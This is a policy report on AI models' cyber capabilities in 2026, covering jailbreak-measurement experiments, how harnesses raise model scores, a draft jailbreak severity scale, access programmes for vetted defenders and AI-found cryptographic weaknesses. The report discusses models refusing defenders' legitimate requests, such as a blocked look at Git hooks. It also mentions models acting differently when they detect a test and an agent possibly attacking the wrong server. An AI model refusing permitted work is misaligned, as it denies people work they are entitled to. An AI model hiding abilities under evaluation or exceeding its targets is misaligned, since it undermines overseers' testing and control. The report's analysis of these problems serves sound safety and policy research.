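Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the June dispute was really about measurement: "what was gained, by which component, over what baseline". They ran two experiments, one on how evaluators count successful jailbreaks and one on which part of a system is responsible for finding flaws.

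### Refusals that a judge counted as successes

In the first experiment, small AI models generated 225 jailbreak attempts against each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attempts asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing e-mail or help with hacking into a computer. Each target model graded the other's answers on how fully they engaged with the request, and a score of 0.6 or more out of 1 counted as a success. By this measure, 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude succeeded.

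One of the researchers then read every answer that the judge had passed, 137 from GPT-4o and 90 from Claude, and kept only those that gave concrete steps for causing harm. That left 103 from GPT-4o, or 45.8% of all attempts, and none from Claude. The judge had often given Claude's refusals high marks because they were neatly structured and followed the requested format. A buyer who used the judge's scores to reject any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both and missed the difference between them.

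The count of zero depends on one strict reader, who judged every answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check how often a second reader would have agreed. Riegler and colleagues therefore also ran three automated graders with a published rubric that gives some credit for partial help. The two graders that scored every answer rated 42.7% and 44% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, and 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's. The gap between the models is well supported, but the finding of "no usable harm" rests on one person's judgement of two models that newer ones had replaced by mid-2026.

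The human check also left out the baseline, because it tested whether an answer was usable but not whether the same instructions could be found with a web search. A phishing template could count as harmful even though criminals already have plenty of them. The 45.8% figure is therefore a better measure of what GPT-4o would produce than of how much danger it added.

Similar doubts apply to tests of newer models. SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8, but Anthropic warned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking. Comparing companies is harder, since each has usually described its safeguards in its own terms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks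 for the two weakest and none for the two strongest.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

For the second experiment, Riegler and colleagues wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type, along with some harmless code that looked suspicious. They searched it with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They built a pipeline of conventional tools around the model, including a search for suspicious code patterns, a collection of hand-made test inputs and a detector for memory errors.

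The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the pattern search, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the labels, leaving the model to write its own test inputs. None of these inputs crashed the program, so the model scored 0 of 9 by that measure. It pointed to two of the nine flawed lines but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

| Setup | Flaws found, out of 9 |
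|---|---|
| Model with the full pipeline | 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, confirmed by a crash | 0 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, confirmed by the line it cited | 2 |

Even in the full pipeline, the only discovery credited to the model duplicated one a conventional tool had made. The tools might have done about as well alone, though Riegler and colleagues report no run without the model. Restricting this model would not have protected anyone, and restricting the tools would have hurt defenders, who use pattern searches and memory-error detectors every day.

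The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the pipeline would work on other software, because the researchers had adjusted it through five versions against the same nine flaws. In an early version, the scoring program read the answers from comments in the code and reported a false 100%. Riegler and colleagues base their argument on the gap between the setups instead. They didn't test a larger model, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger one would have succeeded without the pipeline.

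Work on AgentFlow, a system that designs harnesses automatically, supplies some of that missing evidence. Riegler and colleagues cite its comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, in which pass rates ranged from 20% to 80% with the same model. Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of the work, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and says that AgentFlow's redesigns raised its score from 35.2% to 84.3%. The tasks tested general computer work rather than hacking, but the same design method, running an open-weight model on 192 processors for a week, also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical.

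Harnesses improve defence too. In *Reinforcement Building (2026)*, a study of agents that patch software, one change to a harness raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The harnesses helped by, for example, making a model test its patch before it could finish. They gave the models no new information about vulnerabilities.

The model still matters. *HarnessSafe (2026)* scored how well agents contain attacks that persist in places such as their reusable skills. Switching harnesses around one model moved the score from 39.4 to 62.3, while switching models inside one harness gave scores from 22.7 to 58.7. In the AI Security Institute's hardest network test, newer models succeeded where an older one had failed every time.

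A developer's test result is a minimum, because someone with a better harness may get more out of the same model. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and that testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. Riegler and colleagues accept that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access, because a company that can't tell what others will get out of its model has good reason to limit who uses it. They object only to treating restricted access as sufficient.

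### A draft scale for jailbreaks

On 2 July 2026, the day after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the ratings to get its level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

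Suppose a consultant discovers that an odd phrasing bypasses Fable 5's safeguards. The model then finds a flaw in an image-parsing library and writes a file that crashes it. The consultant gives the same code and an equivalent harness to two models that anyone can download, and both produce an equivalent file within an hour, without expert help.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The consultant's finding |
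|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking an attacker further beyond existing tools | Zero, because the free models do the same |
| Breadth | Working on more targets or kinds of attack | Zero if the phrasing works only for this flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Needing less effort and less skill with language models | High if it works at the first attempt |
| Discoverability | Being easier for attackers to obtain | High if the phrasing is already on a public forum |

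A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the finding is CJS-0 however easy the trick is. If Fable's file instead ran an attacker's code, and no other available tool could achieve that, all four criteria would count. The scorer could then raise the resulting level, for instance because thousands of programs use the library, but could not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a finding at the top of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack.

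The baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, before anything else could, would have been severe, but would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring only the danger a model adds is sensible for a single finding but awkward for a whole industry. If five companies release equally strong models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero because attackers can already do the same things with the other four, even though the five together have made attackers much stronger. The least careful company would in effect set the baseline for everyone. A regulator would need to track that baseline separately by comparing what attackers can do now with what they could do a year ago.

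Exempting work that scores zero on the scale would also be of limited help to defenders. Anthropic uses a similar comparison in Fable 5's safeguards, which aim to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It intends to allow more searches for vulnerabilities those models can find, but still blocks a large share of them as a precaution. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit development until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. Defenders can therefore get from Fable 5 mostly what weaker models already offer, although a stronger model would help them most with the hardest flaws.

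### Who should keep the scale

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They know how jailbreaks work and can test them quickly, but they have an interest in low scores for their own products. They could lower scores most easily through the choice of baseline, because a serious finding scores zero if they take a generous view of what "existing tools" can do.

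Outside testers already complain about this kind of control. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own vulnerability scores. It would prefer an industry body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, whose founding members also include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

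It would be better for a standards body to maintain the criteria and for someone other than the affected developer to score each finding. Public testing centres such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the scoring, provided they published the baseline they used and let the finder and the developer contest it. Governments have their own interests, as the June order showed, and EU officials might not accept a score from the US government. But if the baseline were published, a second country could at least repeat the comparison.

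Even a well-maintained scale shouldn't trigger restrictions by itself. Resilient Cyber points out that CISA stopped basing US federal patching deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they can reach the affected machine. The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls live servers than in a shop's customer-service chatbot.

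### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and the systems built on them. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to things such as public safety. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyber offence as one of four such risks. The code also calls for testing a model with tools and harnesses as good as those likely attackers would have, which partly addresses the criticism that developers measure the model alone.

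The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Another part of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "robust" against manipulation, but gives no working definition. If regulators measured robustness by automated jailbreak rates, they could repeat the error in the first experiment. They have some time to find a better measure, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

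The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university that builds a hacking agent to study it in a laboratory should therefore fall outside the Act. A company that uses the same agent on a client's live network probably can't rely on either exemption.

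These exemptions free researchers from the Act's duties, but they don't give anyone access to a model. A developer can reduce the risk of cyber offence by having its model refuse to write exploits, and the Act doesn't require it to make an exception for defenders. The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. If that developer uses the same safeguards everywhere, the researcher in São Paulo will get the same refusals.

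### Whether harness builders have a role in the Act

Riegler and colleagues claim that the Act has no clear role for someone who builds a harness around another company's model. The duties on systemic risk fall on the model's developer. Under Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, and building a harness uses none. The rules on substantial changes to a system apply only to high-risk systems, and a hacking agent may not be one. A builder who uses a harness only internally might also never place it on the market.

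Under the EU AI Act, a provider is someone who develops an AI system and either sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a security firm that combines an open-weight model with its own harness and uses the result at work appears to be a provider. It is less clear whether someone who publishes only the harness code is a provider, because the code may not be an AI system without a model.

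But being a provider would give the firm few duties. The Act applies its demanding requirements mainly to high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, credit and policing, but not hacking tools. The claim is therefore right that only the model's developer has to assess what a harness makes possible, though this gap results more from the duties the Act sets than from how it defines roles.

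Riegler and colleagues would place a duty to assess on people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and procurement teams. They concede that attackers would ignore it. The duty would not apply to a student who builds a harness and makes no claims about it. A team that reported finding 9 flaws out of 9 would have to say which part of its system found them, and a model's developer would have to present its own results as a minimum and disclose the test conditions.

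## Reserving the strongest models for vetted defenders

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can give the full version to vetted defenders and a more restricted version to everyone else. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran such programmes. Their models have found thousands of serious flaws, but maintainers have fixed only a small share of those in open-source software, and many defenders can't get the strongest models. Defenders' head start is also short, because models that anyone can download catch up in hacking skill after about six months.

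### Choosing who gets what

These programmes are based on differential access, which means shaping access to a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. If a model adds little danger, the developer can promote access by releasing it to everyone and helping defenders adopt it. With a riskier model, the developer can manage access by giving more of its abilities to users who pass stricter checks. A maker of operating systems might get a version with hardly any safeguards, while an independent researcher could use it to write a proof of concept but not to plan an attack on a named target. If a model could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state, the developer would deny access by default and admit only a few defenders, perhaps under supervision.

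Whether to reserve a model for vetted defenders depends first on how capable it is. Britain's AISI has a scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A cautious developer goes by the model's highest score, so a model that rates 2 at reconnaissance and 5 at writing malware counts as a 5.

The developer then considers the defender's maturity, meaning how well it can use the model and keep it from being stolen, and how many other people would be harmed if the defender were hacked. A browser maker rates highly on both. A hack of a water utility would harm many people, but the utility may have no security staff, so the developer might protect it better by giving the model to the company that writes its software. In the most restrictive version, a government could keep the strongest system to itself and run simulated attacks for others. A hospital, for example,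 would receive a report on its weaknesses but have no access to the model.

Supporters of differential access concede that it has drawbacks. Vetting delays legitimate users, and well-funded companies pass it more easily than schools or small clinics. Spies have a reason to break into the systems of the defenders the developer trusts. Tight restrictions can also leave most defenders unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals an equally strong model.

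### The case for building offensive agents

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that defenders should build offensive agents themselves. Its argument starts from the cost of attacks. Writing a good exploit used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers saved tailored attacks for valuable targets. An agent doesn't need to be an expert if its attempts are cheap enough. Suppose that an attempt costs $2 and one in a thousand works. Each success costs $2,000 on average, and the attacks are profitable whenever the average victim yields more than that. A small firm with unusual software, which was never worth a skilled hacker's time, becomes a reasonable target.

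Commercial safeguards don't prevent AI-assisted attacks, because an attacker can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Ordinary defensive tools can find flaws, but they are poor at predicting which ones attackers will use and in what order. An offensive agent can find out by trying to exploit them.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that frequent failures will not necessarily deter criminals from using these tools, because phishing kits were unreliable at first too. Events since they wrote in February 2026 support them, including the first ransomware operation that a model ran from start to finish. They also described agents trained specifically to find unknown flaws as "underexplored", but by August OpenAI was offering such a model to approved customers.

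Zhuo and colleagues propose three safeguards. The first is to test every version of an offensive agent and use the results to decide where it may run and who may use it. This would have the same measurement problems described in the previous section, since a better harness can make a version far more capable than it was when tested. Zhuo and colleagues also point out that existing tests leave out important steps, such as chaining several exploits.

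The second safeguard is to confine the agents to audited cyber ranges, which would copy real systems, have no internet connection, and keep a tamper-evident log of every action. This works for the parser case, because the defender can study a copy of the library anywhere, but not for penetration testing, where the client wants to find weaknesses in its own live network, such as forgotten servers and badly chosen passwords. A rule that allowed offensive agents only on ranges would therefore end one of the main defensive uses of offensive-security research.

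### Whether a defensive-only agent is possible

The third safeguard is to keep the offensive agent on the range and use its findings to train other agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. Developers could then release these agents widely. Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment on whether this works, and the parser case shows where it would be difficult.

They want the offensive agent's discoveries turned into patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't returned. For the parser, the regression test is the image file that crashes the library, so it is also the proof of concept. To write a good patch, the defensive agent must understand that the multiplication wraps round, and it could explain the same thing to an attacker. It could leave out the later work of defeating the random placement of code and running the attacker's instructions. An agent can therefore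 be defensive-only in that it doesn't write full exploits, but one that finds and repairs flaws will always give attackers part of what they need. An agent that watches logs for stolen passwords would be much easier to separate from offensive work.

OpenAI's tests suggest that general and offensive skills overlap heavily. The company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve at finding unknown flaws and building exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the specialised model did better on one test of exploit writing, but that the general model did best on a harder test under the standard limit on steps. The harder test asks for a full exploit against Chrome's JavaScript engine. A company that released only general models would therefore still release considerable offensive skill.

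In practice, developers separate the uses with safeguards instead of separate models. Anthropic did so again with the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The separation therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, and a jailbreak can remove it.

Zhuo and colleagues think keeping expert hacking agents in responsible hands would be even harder than building them. They suggest controls on access, although they argue earlier in the paper that such controls fail once capable models are widely available. These positions are consistent if access controls only delay misuse.

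### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. In June it admitted roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, and added industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

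Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

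Anthropic also searches free software for vulnerabilities itself. Six outside security firms try to reproduce what its models find and write reports for the maintainers. Some findings go to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The counts on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) show how much work remains after a model finds a vulnerability.

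| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms review it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirm it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports it to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The true figure may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those flaws may not exist. Judging by these figures, it had also yet to report roughly 4,000 findings that the firms had confirmed, though some of these duplicate known bugs. By May several maintainers had said they were short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

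In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger in about September. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Eighteen flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws should therefore probably be adjusted downward, since many partners' findings were at an early stage and outsiders could not check them.

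In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects to having to take such results on trust. He also denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete one of its test networks. Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it does publish a hash of each one, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding, but not that the finding was serious.

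### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels above ordinary use. The last row of the table comes from an OpenAI test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, and some individuals by exception |
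| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Exploit development, penetration testing, red teaming |
| Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra | No | No | Yes |
| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The test used GPT-5.6 Sol for the first two levels and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Its tasks were ones that OpenAI intends for Red, so Blue was bound to do badly, and the test measured whether the models complied more than how well they did the work. Still, a defender on Blue who needs to show that a flaw is exploitable will usually get a refusal.

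OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. An organisation must describe its security work and planned tasks, and the person applying for it must show a government ID. Under OpenAI's contract terms for the programme, customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not share their access, and OpenAI can suspend it at its sole discretion without a refund. If somebody misuses their access, customers must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims, without a cap. A three-person consultancy might not accept that risk, though a bank probably can.

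OpenAI monitors use of the programme, and approval doesn't entitle a customer to zero data retention, under which its requests are deleted at once. Organisations that already have zero data retention must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model. Anthropic was stricter in April, when its *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with zero data retention. Logs help a developer catch misuse, but they also contain details of unpatched flaws, which a consultant may have promised a client not to show to outsiders.

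Anthropic runs its own Cyber Verification Program for people outside Glasswing. The programme now has three levels. Business customers who use the enterprise plan or the API can apply for any of them, and customers on smaller plans can apply for Defense Access. Independent researchers, maintainers and bug bounty hunters apply as individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, which is quick for a licence but slow for someone responding to an attack. An earlier version of the rules let verified users develop exploits but kept ransomware and mass data theft off limits to all applicants.

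Other programmes admit fewer people. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a handful of approved customers. Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview, so each stronger model still seems to find flaws its predecessors missed. OpenAI's researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Each exploit could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI has reported many more discoveries than fixes, though Google has fixed a serious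 Chrome flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found.

### Who is left out

Refusals affect defenders on ordinary accounts first. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Graham Helton described asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The model's safeguards blocked the request. There was some reason for the block, since attackers can abuse such scripts, but studying a new feature before attackers do is ordinary defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Vetting didn't always solve this. OpenAI's earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers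 who already had access complained of persistent refusals.

Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red. They can use GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models that completed AISI's hardest network test, only with its standard safeguards. Students and lecturers face the same limit as individuals, so a university that wants to study exploits with OpenAI's best models needs approval as an organisation. A small security company may use Daybreak on a client's systems with the client's permission, but may not build it into a product for customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

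Open-source maintainers receive vulnerability reports whether or not they have access to the model. Anthropic has supported an effort to help them sort through these reports and plans to admit more maintainers of critical projects. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, but Anthropic accepts that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

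Giving access mainly to large suppliers makes sense for shared software, since everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access, but it doesn't help a hospital that wrote its own booking system. If Zhuo and colleagues are right about costs, cheap agents will lead attackers to target this kind of neglected software, whose owners are the least likely to pass the vetting.

Defenders outside the United States depend on American companies and, at times, on the American government. After the June shutdown, more than 100 US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud service for government work (Anthropic, *Verified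 U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

AISI tests models for Britain, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to test them too, but neither arrangement lets a hospital in Lyon or a software company in Prague use a model. Anthropic said in May that it would work with allied governments to add partners, so for now those governments can request additions but can't require them.

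### Wide release or restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us* (2026) that developers should release the strongest closed models widely and watch for abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. They also have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means. Criminals can retrain open-weight models, and Saxe doubts that many would rely on a closed model whose developer can observe and block them. Restrictions would then mostly affect defenders.

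He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he warns, much of the democratic world could end up running Chinese models that execute commands on its servers. He accepts that such releases would help some attackers but thinks dependence on Chinese models would be worse.

Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved existing methods of attack and hadn't caused a crisis. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November weakens this part of the case. Some of those attackers used cheap open models, as Saxe would expect. Others used resold access to closed models, so they accepted the risk of being monitored or let a reseller take it.

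Anthropic argues that restricting access gives the owners of important software time to find and repair their worst flaws before similar models spread. In June, it expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI restricted its Astra model for a similar reason, after concluding that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its risk scale. When Astra was close to release, only a limited group of testers was to get its full cyber abilities, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

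OpenAI adds that a model with fewer safeguards can cause harm when the model itself misbehaves, as well as when its user does. A background check on the customer does not stop an agent from attacking the wrong server, so OpenAI encourages customers to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them. Such a reviewer would be just as useful under Saxe's wide release.

### What six or seven months are worth

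The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. With that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber in May or June 2027. The gap varies from test to test and could widen after another jump in ability, but it is close to the low end of Anthropic's forecast.

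A six-month lead gives a company with its own engineers time to fix many flaws. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't patch as quickly. Between about September and early November, Anthropic's count of patched open-source flaws grew by roughly 100 a month. At that rate, patching the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years. Many of them will turn out to be minor or mistaken. Even so, the lead would have to be several times longer, or maintainers would need much more help, for Glasswing to protect open-source software as well as it protects its members.

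The evidence supports restricting a model for some months after a large jump in ability, but not indefinitely. An immediate wide release would give attackers the model before anyone had patched anything. Once an open-weight model can perform a task, however, criminals can download it and avoid vetting, so a closed model's refusal mainly slows defenders. Developers could therefore set a review date when they impose each restriction, and relax restrictions on tasks that open-weight models can already perform.

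Export controls can do little to lengthen the lead, because the Wassenaar exemption for the public domain covers freely published models. A government could require a licence before publication, but this would bind only developers under its jurisdiction, and some of the most advanced open-weight models are Chinese. An American licence requirement would stop American companies from publishing their models while the Chinese ones stayed available, which is the outcome Saxe fears.

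## Attacks on cryptography found by AI: what was published and what was withheld in 2026

Developers who restrict a model must still decide what to publish about its discoveries, and in 2026 the hardest decisions concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. In November Anthropic published results on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, and an expert panel assessed them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but withheld the methods and the algorithms' names. There is a good case for some secrecy, because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. But defenders had to guess what to replace first, and the NSA reportedly gained the kind of say over research that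 it had sought from universities around 1980.

| | HAWK, July | Lattice results, November | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the target in use? | No | Yes, increasingly | Yes |
| Who knew before the public? | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, Britain and at least one other company |
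| What could outsiders check? | The paper and working code | The proofs | Nothing |
| What could defenders do? | Drop the scheme | Keep migrating, with larger keys and a backup algorithm | Migrate sooner |

### HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached the real website, or a phone check that an update came from its maker. Anyone who recovers the signer's private key can forge the signature. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break most signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST invited new designs. One of them, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

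HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow a faster attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices. The attack halves the effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the size of the keys, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

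Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it, with demonstration code, on 28 July. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. No one had deployed HAWK, so no one had to replace it.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, by 200 to 800 times. The weakened version has 7 rounds instead of 10, but the attack still needs an impossible amount of data, so nobody can run it. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

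Green also thought the timing was fortunate, because AI has become good at breaking cryptography just as the world is choosing new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). The best outcome would be more confidence in the algorithms that survive.

### The lattice results

NIST has already chosen ML-KEM and ML-DSA as its main replacements. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are efficient because they use lattices with a repeating structure. Anthropic found a way for a quantum computer to exploit this structure.

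With an exponential attack, doubling the size of each structured piece squares the attacker's work. Anthropic's attack is quasi-polynomial, so the work grows much more slowly as the pieces get larger. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the pieces at a fixed size and gain security by adding more of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, concludes that the new attack on these standards is far slower than the old ones. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions.

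Anthropic gave several panel members the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Record reported that the proofs are checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors intend, as Green had warned in July. The panel used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost.

The panel advised defenders to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level their systems can support, and consider hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them. Knowing that an attack on a widely used algorithm failed helps defenders and is of little use to criminals.

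NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### The December announcement

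The public first heard of the other discovery from the US government. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the accompanying guidance told operators to remove several unapproved algorithms without saying that anyone had broken them.

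Three days later the companies confirmed that they were the source. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and that both would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

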